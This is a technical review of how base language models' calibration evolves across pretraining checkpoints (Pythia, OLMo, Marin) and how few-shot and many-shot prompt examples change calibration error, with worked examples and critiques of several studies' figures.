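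## How does calibration change during pretraining?

A base model becomes well calibrated on ordinary text very early in pretraining and stays that way while its accuracy keeps rising. Its calibration on facts and exam questions starts out poor and improves over much more of the run. Most of this evidence comes from a single Pythia model. Newer checkpoints from much longer training runs suggest that calibration on trivia questions changes little in the later stages, even as the model learns thousands of new facts.

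### What open checkpoints allow

Checkpoints let researchers hold a model's size fixed and vary only the amount of training. Pythia has 154 of them for each of its eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps, or weight updates, on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step. The developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and another 11 within the first 1,000, when a model changes fastest. Since all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, differences between them at the same step can't come from the data. The suite also has nine extra runs of each size up to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds, which could show how much calibration varies by chance.

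The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, cover both the start of training and stages that Pythia never reached. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model of the next generation, Olmo 3, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) list 5.93 trillion training tokens in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, about 20 times as many as for Pythia.

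### One Pythia model from step 256 to step 143,000

Zhu and colleagues tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at about ten checkpoints: steps 256 and 512, then step 2,000 and each doubling after that, and finally step 143,000. The tasks were the same three they had used to compare model sizes.

| Task | Accuracy during training | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | keeps rising | drops very early, then stays low |
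| Facts (names in Wikipedia text) | almost zero before step 1,000, then rises | very poor before step 1,000, then improves |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | barely rises | keeps falling, but rises at the last checkpoint |

On ordinary text, a model can be well calibrated long before it is good at predicting. At step 512, the model had been trained on about 1.1 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its training text.

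On facts, the checkpoints before step 1,000 got almost nothing right at any level of confidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to weights that were still close to random and could not produce sensible probabilities. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a network with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly over some 50,000 tokens. It is nearly always wrong but never confident, so its calibration error is tiny.

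The choice of test positions may explain more. This test covers only places where a name comes next, which can make a calibrated model look overconfident, as the previous section described. The distortion should be strongest in a model that has learned little except common words and short phrases, because its top choice is usually a word such as "the" and rarely a name.

On MMLU, ECE fell while accuracy stayed close to chance, the same pattern Zhu and colleagues found across model sizes. Here too, the model may just have lost a bias toward particular answer letters.

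The rise in ECE at step 143,000 has no clear explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting only as a hypothesis, because Pythia has no later checkpoints to test it on. Overfitting seems unlikely, since Pythia was trained on its text only about once. The paper calls 1,000 steps an "epoch", which normally means a full pass through the training data. With accuracy near chance, even a small shift toward one answer letter could raise the ECE, and that shift might be gone 1,000 steps later. Measuring ECE at steps 141,000 and 142,000 would show whether the rise is part of a trend.

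Zhu and colleagues studied only one model size to save time and computation, and other sizes may behave differently. They tested few checkpoints, all from one training run. They report the calibration errors only in charts, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its magnitude.

### Why a barely trained model can be calibrated

As the first section noted, a model that always outputs the overall word frequencies is calibrated. It is unsure about every prediction, and right to be. The same holds for a model that has learned a little more. Suppose a model reduces everything before the next word to some summary S, such as the last word or the last two words, and gives each candidate its true frequency after that summary:

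p(word) = P(word | S).

Among all the positions where the model gives a word a probability of 20%, the word follows 20% of the time for each summary, and so 20% of the time overall. The model is therefore calibrated however crude the summary is.

For example, suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words but 25% of the words after "of", and "of" fills 3% of positions. A model that ignores the context gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere, while a model that uses the last word gives it 25% after "of" and about 4.4% elsewhere. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a lower log loss on whether "the" comes next (0.191 nats instead of 0.199) because it separates the likely places from the unlikely ones. A model can keep refining its summary of the context in this way during training, so accuracy can rise for the whole run while ECE stays flat, as it did on ordinary text.

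Real models seem to learn in roughly this order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to about 78,000 words in context with how often each word appeared in the training text, both on its own and after the one, two, three or four words preceding it. The models' probabilities first came to resemble the frequencies of single words. They then moved toward frequencies based on more and more preceding words, and away from those based on fewer.

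The study covered 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two non-transformer architectures. The order was the same in every model, though larger models moved further from the short-sequence statistics. Zhu and colleagues followed only one model size, but this result makes it more plausible that early calibration on ordinary text is common to all sizes.

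The resemblance does not by itself show that a model is calibrated, because Michaelov and colleagues measured it with correlations between log-probabilities. Doubling every log-probability would not change such a correlation, but it would turn a probability of 50% into 25% and one of 10% into 1%. Once these were rescaled to add up to 1, the model would be far too confident in its top choices. The correlations show which statistics a model has picked up, but the evidence that its probabilities are also about the right size comes from the ECE results.

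Getting frequencies right is also an easy way to lower the loss, so it fits the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues that pretraining makes all the corrections that are easy to learn. Calibration on exam questions may take longer because it depends on skills that models learn later. A model has to recognize the exam format before it can learn how to spread its probability over the answer letters. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to copy first, then to change letter case and word form, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge, and finally to do most of the harder, multi-step tasks. The order was similar in all the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs, where 1 would mean the same order.

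### A controlled test with artificial grammars

Natural text mixes facts, styles and formats, which makes it hard to tell why calibration improves. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by training small models on sequences of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar is a set of rules that expands one starting symbol, level by level, into a full sequence. Each of the five levels had two possible sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 grammars.

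For some models, many training sequences also began with labels that identified the rules used to generate the text. ECE fell during training with or without these labels. Training on next-token prediction alone improved calibration, even though the text contained no real-world facts or exam questions.

When the researchers in the same experiment tested the models without labels, all of them had about the same average loss, but their ability to continue a sequence grammatically differed greatly.

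| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% grammatical | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with labels inferred the grammar poorly from a few symbols but caught up when given more. A failure confined to the first few symbols barely changes an average over whole sequences.

### Is it size or compute?

Zhu and colleagues found that calibration on MMLU improved with model size when the amount of training text was fixed, and with the amount of training text when model size was fixed. Both changes also increase pretraining compute, so the results are consistent with calibration depending only on compute.

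Comparing a fully trained small model with a larger one that has used the same compute helps separate the effect of model size from that of training compute. Using the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, training the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model took 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The 12-billion-parameter model uses about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per step, so it reaches the same total after about 16,700 steps. The nearest checkpoint is step 17,000.

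| | Pythia, 1.4 billion, step 143,000 | Pythia, 12 billion, step 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 36 billion |
| Compute (operations) | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| Tokens per parameter | 214 | 3 |

If only compute matters, the two models should be about equally well calibrated. If adding parameters helps more than adding training text, the larger model should be better calibrated, and if text helps more, the smaller one should be. Matching by compute also pairs the larger model at step 5,000 with the finished 410-million-parameter model, and at step 33,000 with the finished 2.8-billion-parameter model. These comparisons would require no new training because the checkpoints already exist.

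Zhu and colleagues did not make this comparison. The earlier comparison of three tiny byte-level models comes closest, but those models were trained on similar amounts of text with different amounts of compute.

Two Olmo 3 models form a more modern pair. After 20% of its training, the 32-billion-parameter model had used about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than the 2.5 × 10²³ used by the finished 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of both models on three sets of factual questions.

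| Questions | Olmo 3, 7 billion, finished | Olmo 3, 32 billion, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| Jeopardy (quiz show clues) | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The accuracies differ too little to distort a comparison of calibration error much. But Wang and colleagues report calibration error only as an average over several checkpoints from 40% of training onward.

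A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from a finished model because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of training, and often switch to cleaner text. Wang and colleagues also tested Marin, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 1.4 points between 4.8 and 11.1 trillion tokens, then by 7.7 points over the next 1.3 trillion, probably because of these late changes in training. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 17,000 may therefore do worse than a model of that size would after a complete run on 36 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues also note some instability in that model's learning curves, so averaging several neighbouring checkpoints would be safer.

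### A rounding problem in Pythia

The number format also matters when measuring Pythia's calibration. Many programs run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that using bfloat16 raises the log loss of the 70-million-parameter model from 4.55 to 6.68 nats per token.

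The cause is rounding in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In this model the scores have a median of 1,061, but the top two typically differ by only 0.73. Between 1,024 and 2,048, bfloat16 can represent only every eighth whole number, so two scores that differ by 0.73 usually round to the same value, which makes the tokens equally likely. If the scores fall on either side of a rounding boundary, they end up 8 apart, and one token becomes about 3,000 times as likely as the other, when the true ratio is about 2.

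Storing the weights in bfloat16 does no harm if the arithmetic uses 32 bits, which gives a loss of 4.56. The figures apply only to the smallest of the eight main models, but if the shared offset differs between sizes or checkpoints, 16-bit arithmetic could produce a spurious trend in calibration.

### Does confidence keep up with what a model learns?

A model learns new facts throughout pretraining and also loses some. Wang and colleagues tested whether its confidence changes accordingly, using the two Olmo 3 models at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of training and the last three available checkpoints of Marin. The prompt contained five solved examples. For each question, they searched for the model's ten most likely answers, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. They took the highest total as the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues used a similar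 method, but with random samples instead of a search.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, first to last checkpoint tested | Average ECE (approximate) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, TriviaQA | 59.5% to 65.6% | 0.07 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, Jeopardy | 72.1% to 78.6% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion, TriviaQA | 69.7% to 77.7% | 0.04–0.05 | 0.01–0.02 |
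| Olmo 3, 32 billion, Jeopardy | 83.7% to 88.8% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Marin, 8 billion, TriviaQA | 68.4% to 76.5% | 0.05–0.06 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Marin, 8 billion, Jeopardy | 80.4% to 86.3% | 0.02–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |

The models were fairly well calibrated on average in these late stages. The larger Olmo model had a lower error on TriviaQA and about the same error on Jeopardy, but it was also trained with far more compute. The averages don't show whether the error rose or fell from one checkpoint to the next.

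The last column is more informative about change over time. The correction is a curve that maps each confidence to a better-calibrated one. Wang and colleagues fitted it only on earlier checkpoints (10% to 30% of training for Olmo 3), but it still removed most of the error on TriviaQA at later checkpoints. A given confidence must therefore have corresponded to nearly the same accuracy throughout, even though the model had several times as much training by the end.

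Good calibration over all questions doesn't prove that a model's confidence changes as it learns or forgets facts, because most facts stay either learned or unlearned between checkpoints. For example, a model that can name the capital of France 40% of the way through training can still name it at the end. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the problem by using an earlier checkpoint's confidences to predict whether later checkpoints' answers were correct. For the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA, these outdated confidences still had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the model's current ones.

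The researchers therefore looked at what they call contrast sets, questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another gets wrong. Between 40% and 100% of training, the smaller Olmo model changed in this way on 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions. It gained 527 and lost 226. Exactly one of the two answers to each of these questions is right, so they converted the two confidences, p₁ and p₂, into the chance that the first checkpoint is the right one:

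p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

If both checkpoints are 80% confident, the result is 50%. If they are 80% and 40% confident, it is 86%.

On these questions, copied confidences have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, which is no better than chance. The model's current confidences reached 0.73 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.81 for the larger one, partly because later checkpoints are both more confident and more often right. When gains and losses count equally, the smaller model was more confident at the checkpoint with the right answer about 65% of the time and the larger one about 68%, so confidence only loosely follows what the model has learned and forgotten.

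Calibration was also worse here, with an ECE between 0.08 and 0.14 for the three models. Some of this error is probably noise, since each contrast set has only about 500 to 800 questions, and some may come from the formula, which treats the two checkpoints as independent. Even confidence estimators that the researchers trained on the same checkpoints had an error of 0.06 to 0.12.

Estimators transferred well from early checkpoints to later ones, but not the other way. An estimator trained on the smaller Olmo model at 10% of its training had an AUROC of 0.87 on the finished model, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the finished model itself. The estimator trained on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.67 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that the internal features that signal confidence tend to persist once formed, while later training adds new ones that an early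 checkpoint lacks.

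## Do in-context examples improve calibration or harm it?

Studies disagree about whether solved examples in the prompt improve a base model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that putting five examples before each question improved it. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that a single example usually made it worse. Much of the disagreement comes from how the models behaved without examples. Kadavath's zero-shot prompts listed lettered options, which showed what kind of answer to give, while some of Zhang's did not name the possible answers. A model whose accuracy and confidence are both low has a low calibration error, and one example is enough to raise at least one of them.

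### Five examples on BIG Bench

Kadavath and colleagues compared 0-shot and 5-shot prompts on the BIG Bench multiple-choice tasks, using lettered options. Calibration was usually good without examples and improved with five. They did not test one to four examples, so their results don't show how one or two would affect calibration.

The improvement also depends on the task. Neither 5 nor 20 examples corrected the models' bias against choosing "none of the above", as an earlier section described.

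### Models judging their own answers

Examples helped more when models judged their own answers. The same team had models answer trivia questions, solve arithmetic and GSM8K word problems, complete short passages (Lambada) and write small Python programs (HumanEval). The team then gave each model a question with one of its own answers and asked it to label the answer true or false. In some versions, the prompt also listed five answers sampled from the model, so that the model could compare them.

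As noted earlier, the zero-shot probabilities of "True" were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. But the "zero-shot" prompt used for the charts showing this contained six examples, which the researchers wrote by hand and reused for every task. Three of the proposed answers were true and three were false, which may have encouraged probabilities near 50%, though the experiment doesn't test that.

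With 20 examples drawn from the task being tested, calibration became reasonably good. The improvement could come from the larger number of examples, their closer match to the task, or both. On GSM8K and the programming task, however, the six fixed examples seemed to work better than the 20 for picking out answers that were likely to be right.

Kadavath and colleagues report that more examples improved calibration more than resolution, measured by AUROC. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a 52% chance of being correct and the other half 48%, when 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are correct. If examples lead it to give 80% and 20% instead, its probabilities match its accuracy, but its AUROC stays the same because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

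| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "True" | 52% and 48% | 80% and 20% |
| Calibration error | 0.28 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The model already ranked its answers equally well before it saw the examples. It learned only how far apart to put the probabilities.

Few-shot examples can improve calibration but worsen separation, leaving a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for deciding which answers to trust. In one comparison in *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), they cut the ECE from 0.447 to 0.235, but the AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.584.

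### Self-judgement and model size

Larger models were better at judging their own answers, and their zero-shot calibration was usually less poor. The answers that a model rated more likely true than false were correct considerably more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

The Brier score shows little of this progress on arithmetic, GSM8K and programming because small models get almost every question wrong on these tasks. A model that is right 1% of the time can give every answer a 1% chance of being right and get a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.01. A model that is right 40% of the time would score 0.24 if it gave every answer a 40% chance, and to reach 0.01 it would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the small models are well calibrated on these tasks only because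 their predictions are trivial.

### LLaMA with zero to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. For each test question, they drew examples at random from the training set. They ran each experiment ten times, averaged the results, and used ten bins to calculate the ECE.

Four of the tasks involve classifying text. The model labels film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2, identifies the topic of news stories in AGNews, and judges whether a passage supports a statement in CB and RTE. The other four (OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, Strategy QA and World Tree) need some reasoning, and their examples included a written explanation before each answer.

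| LLaMA, 30 billion | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.112 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
| AGNews | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 82.1%, 0.049 | 85.5%, 0.047 |
| CB | 50.0%, 0.069 | 69.6%, 0.312 | 81.4%, 0.192 | 79.6%, 0.181 |
| RTE | 67.2%, 0.023 | 74.2%, 0.051 | 74.8%, 0.048 | 75.2%, 0.058 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6%, 0.036 | 56.1%, 0.231 | 64.8%, 0.206 | 66.2%, 0.191 |
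| CommonsenseQA | 35.6%, 0.048 | 58.9%, 0.232 | 64.4%, 0.283 | – |
| Strategy QA | 45.0%, 0.204 | 61.9%, 0.154 | 67.2%, 0.161 | 66.2%, 0.193 |
| World Tree | 53.4%, 0.112 | 57.0%, 0.211 | 64.6%, 0.206 | – |

*Accuracy, then ECE*

Across these eight tasks and all three model sizes, the first example raised the ECE in 21 of 24 cases. The exceptions were AGNews for the two larger models and Strategy QA for the largest.

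On SST-2, one example doubled the calibration error, but the error then fell with each increase in the number of examples and was back to its zero-shot level with eight. The measured effect of examples therefore depends on how many are used. On most of the reasoning tasks, the error stayed well above its zero-shot level as more examples were added.

The results for CB are the least reliable. All three zero-shot accuracies match multiples of 1/56, which suggests that the test had only 56 questions. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE above 0.1. Averaging ten runs doesn't correct this, because the small sample inflates the ECE of every run.

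The paper also contains conflicting figures. In its main table, the 30-billion-parameter model got 95.8% of the SST-2 reviews right with four examples and had an ECE of 0.458. At that accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.042 to the ECE, so the rest would have to come from underconfidence, and the average confidence would have to be below 60%. But the paper also states that almost all of this model's confidences were above 80%. This report uses the ECE of 0.112 from the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

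A table of variances gives yet another set of SST-2 errors: 0.339, 0.139, 0.126 and 0.310 for one, two, three and four examples. Only the values for two and three examples agree with the detailed results. The paper's claim that calibration gets worse as accuracy improves relies partly on the higher figures, so it deserves little weight.

### A low error from a model that can't do the task

The zero-shot prompt for SST-2 was a review followed by the word "Sentiment:", with no mention of "positive" or "negative". With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model got 48.3% of the reviews right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and had an ECE of 0.038. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 52.1%, which means the model was close to undecided on most reviews.

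The 13-billion-parameter model had exactly the same accuracy, which suggests that both models gave every review the same label. Their low calibration errors show that they were unsure, like the model in the first section that gives each answer letter a probability of 25%, but not that they could tell an easy review from a hard one.

One in-context example shows the model which labels to use, and its accuracy jumps. The model stays calibrated only if its confidence rises by the same amount. On SST-2, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.0% with one example, but its confidence did not rise as much. Its one-shot calibration error was 0.163. Only 7% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that error, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.093.

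This example doubled the calibration error but almost certainly made the model's probabilities more useful. If the model had given every review the same confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.25 without examples and 0.09 with one.

On AGNews, by contrast, the 30-billion-parameter model was inaccurate and badly calibrated without examples. With one example, its accuracy rose from 37% to 83% and its average confidence in its answer rose from 21% to 82%. Confidence and accuracy then stayed within about a percentage point of each other as more examples were added.

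However, poor zero-shot performance can't explain every increase in ECE. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, adding the first example raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.040 to 0.241, while its accuracy went from 30.8% to 29.8%. The example harmed calibration by making the model much more confident without making it more accurate. If its confidence had been the same on every question, its Brier score would have worsened from about 0.21 to 0.27.

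### The effect of writing out the reasoning

On the reasoning tasks, the prompt asked only for an answer, but the examples also included explanations. So the first example probably showed the model the format and also led it to write out its reasoning before answering.

Reasoning can cause overconfidence when researchers measure a model's confidence by the probability it gives its answer after reasoning. Suppose a model reasons through a question ten times, reaching the right answer, C, in six attempts and the wrong answer, A, in four. By the time it writes "So, the answer is:", its reasoning has almost settled which letter comes next. The probability of that letter measures how well it agrees with the reasoning, so it is about 95% in every attempt, including the four wrong ones. The model's confidence is therefore about 95%, but its accuracy is 60%.

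This resolves an apparent conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that base models were underconfident after reasoning through maths problems. They measured confidence as the share of samples that agree on an answer. By that measure, confidence in C would be only 60%, which is too low if the most common answer is usually right. The same ten attempts can therefore look underconfident by their measure and overconfident by the other.

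Zhang's results are consistent with reasoning causing much of the calibration error. With four examples, the largest model's ECE was 0.161 to 0.283 on the reasoning tasks and 0.048 to 0.112 on SST-2, AGNews and RTE. But the reasoning tasks are also harder, and the paper doesn't compare examples with and without explanations on the same questions, which would show how much of the error comes from the examples themselves.

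The two studies also used different models, and Kadavath's questions all had lettered options and involved no written reasoning. The closest match in Zhang's study is a classification task whose possible answers appear in the prompt, such as RTE. On RTE, the largest model's ECE stayed low, rising from 0.023 to between 0.048 and 0.060. The direction of the change still differs between the studies, but the change is small, and the choice of bins or questions could account for it.

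### Do examples harm larger models more?

Zhang and colleagues say that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse as models grow, and they illustrate this with SST-2 and OpenBookQA. The detailed results, averaged over all eight tasks, give this claim little support.

| LLaMA model | ECE, no examples | ECE, 1 example | ECE, 4 examples | Accuracy, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
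| 7 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 13 billion | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 67% |
| 30 billion | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 74% |

With four examples, accuracy rises clearly with model size, but calibration error does not consistently rise or fall. The averages also include opposite trends on individual datasets. On AGNews with one example, calibration error falls from 0.105 to 0.084 to 0.043 as the models get larger. On SST-2, the largest model has the highest calibration error with any number of examples, including none. On the reasoning tasks, the largest models have both high accuracy and high calibration error. A later section covers how confident they are when they are wrong.

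Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved much more clearly with model size, across a wider range of sizes and many more tasks. Three sizes of LLaMA on eight tasks are too few to overturn that result, but the LLaMA results suggest that it may not extend to prompts with labels that aren't letters or with written reasoning.

### Newer models on the same task

Zhang and colleagues ran some of the same tests on two newer base models and on several models with instruction tuning or other post-training. The comparison is clearest on AGNews.

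| Model | Accuracy, no examples | ECE, no examples | ECE, 1 example | ECE, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion (base) | 44.7% | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion (base) | 37.0% | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion (base) | 57.3% | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Mistral, 7 billion (base) | 78.0% | 0.193 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion (post-trained) | 81.0% | 0.043 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
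| Vicuna, 7 billion (post-trained) | 74.0% | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.109 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion (post-trained) | 79.3% | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.127 |

One example improved calibration in both newer base models. Mistral's ECE fell by more than two thirds, even though its accuracy rose only from 78% to 84.7%. On CB, however, the first example raised the ECE of both models, as it had for LLaMA, but the test set is so small that these figures are unreliable.

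Newer base models can also be badly calibrated without examples. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on working out what a user wants from a short message. The zero-shot ECE was 0.396 for the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, 0.220 for the Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion, and 0.173 for the Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion. The study estimated confidence approximately, from free-text answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but they do show that base models don't always have low zero-shot calibration error.

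### Hundreds of examples

Recent models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of examples. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the base models Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen1.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The easier tasks included SST-2, AGNews and CommonsenseQA, and the harder ones were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects.

For each question, the researchers used six sets of examples, generated ten candidate answers with each set, and combined the probabilities. They then measured the entropy of the combined distribution, which also rises when different sets lead the model to different answers.

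On the easier tasks, the first few examples lowered entropy and later ones made little difference. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 and Mistral generally needed several hundred examples to substantially lower entropy and raise accuracy. Qwen1.5 was less consistent, and on some puzzles it did about as well with 10 examples as with 240. In one test with 128 examples, uncertainty rose on 8.65% of the questions, although it fell on average.

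The AUROC for separating Llama 3.1's right answers from its wrong ones by entropy stayed high and nearly constant as the number of examples grew. More examples also barely changed this separation in Kadavath's test, which used the model's self-judgement instead of entropy.

Entropy can fall without calibration improving. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. If its average confidence rises from 72% to 86%, it remains well calibrated, but if its confidence rises to 95%, its calibration error grows to at least 0.10. The model becomes more accurate and less uncertain in both cases, and its AUROC could stay the same. Researchers would need to compare confidence with accuracy at each prompt length to tell which case occurs with hundreds of in-context examples.

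### Models with further training

Post-trained models show no steady improvement with more examples either. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested an instruction-tuned Flan-T5 model on seven classification tasks. Examples clearly lowered the ECE on two tasks, from 0.231 to 0.129 on recognizing users' requests and from 0.318 to 0.271 on hate speech. On the other five, the ECE changed by less than 0.05 in either direction.

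Some of the calibration errors in that study are implausibly large. On SST-2, the model was right 94.7% of the time without examples but had an ECE of 0.907, which would require an average confidence below 15%. SST-2 has only two options, so if their probabilities added up to 1, the more likely one would have a probability of at least 50%. The researchers may not have rescaled the probabilities, so the figures are better evidence of changes in calibration error than of its absolute level.

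*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) found a similarly irregular pattern in more recent models, most of them instruction-tuned. Accuracy usually rose with more examples, while the ECE changed unpredictably. On a test of whether a model should call an outside tool, the ECE got worse even though accuracy was stable.

They also show that the examples contain information about calibration that these models don't use. As a model reads the prompt, it assigns probabilities to each example's possible labels before it reaches the correct one. Comparing these probabilities with the correct labels shows how far to trust the model's confidence on that task. If a model is 95% confident on each of 20 examples but gets only 14 right, its confidence on the next question should probably be closer to 70%.

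Dhar and colleagues trained a separate network with 610,000 parameters to make this correction using only the model's probabilities and the example labels. On tasks and models not seen in training, the network cut average ECE by 41% to 73%. With randomly chosen examples, it reduced the ECE of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.122 to 0.045.

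## Why would examples in the prompt change confidence?

Solved examples can rule out answers that don't fit the task, which should raise a base model's confidence. They can also shift probability from one allowed answer to another, which should raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others. Features of the examples that are unrelated to the right answer, such as which label comes last, also affect a model's predictions and can make it overconfident in one label and underconfident in another.

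### What an example conveys

| What the examples show | Justified effect on confidence |
|---|---|
| the answer format | raises it |
| the set of allowed labels | raises it |
| how common each label is | moves probability between the labels |
| how hard the task is | raises or lowers it toward the model's success rate |

Most of the jump in confidence from the first example probably comes from the model learning the answer format and the label set. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer token for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. On AGNews, which has four topics, it was 3.92 nats without examples. Four equally likely topics would give only 1.39 nats, so much of the probability must have been on other tokens. One example cut the entropy to 0.65. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, one example cut the entropy from 4.11 to 1.44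 and raised average confidence from 8% to 58%.

Examples in the prompt can raise a model's confidence without teaching it anything about the text to be classified. Suppose a model gives a film review 12% "Positive", 8% "Negative" and 80% other tokens. Adding an example moves the 80% onto the two labels in the same proportion, so they get 60% and 40%. The model's confidence has risen from 12% to 60%, but the ratio between the labels is still 3 to 2. Many researchers rescale the two labels to sum to 100%, which gives a confidence of 60% both with and without the example.

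The frequency of labels in the prompt is weak evidence of their frequency in the task. If a prompt has three Positive reviews and one Negative, a forecaster with no prior idea of the proportion would estimate (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, for Positive. This estimate should influence the prediction for an ambiguous review but hardly affect the prediction for a clear one. It is justified only if the examples are drawn at random from the same source as the question. The order of randomly drawn examples carries no information, so reversing them should not change the prediction.

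Models seem to make little use of what the examples show about how hard a task is, as the correction network of Dhar and colleagues suggested. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that the label set, the kind of text and the format can matter more than whether the examples' labels are correct.

### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how the prompt affects GPT-3 (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion). They found that the order of the examples could matter as much as which examples were chosen. With four examples from SST-2, the smallest GPT-3 model classified between 54.3% and 93.4% of reviews correctly, depending on the order of the examples. In one prompt with two examples, swapping them reduced its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

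They traced this instability to three biases, which they measured mainly in the 2.7-billion-parameter model:

- **Majority label bias.** The model favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On LAMA, a test of completing factual statements, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. With a single example, the model often just repeats its label. This explains why accuracy on DBPedia fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one.
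- **Recency bias.** The model favours answers near the end of the prompt. On LAMA, it overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the fourth's by 16.1.
- **Common token bias.** The model favours words that are common in pretraining text. DBPedia has equally many texts on each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The label of the last example can influence a model's answer more than the most frequent label does. When three Positive examples were followed by one Negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews Negative, although the examples gave, if anything, a weak reason to favour Positive.

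Larger models were usually more accurate, but their accuracy still depended on which examples were in the prompt. With four examples on AGNews, the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.9 points across different choices of examples. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters and also found that greater size helps but does not guarantee low variance.

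### Dividing out the answer to an empty question

Zhao and colleagues estimate a prompt's bias by replacing the question with meaningless text such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same probability. In one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being Positive. To correct the bias, they divide each label's probability for the real question by that label's probability for the meaningless text.

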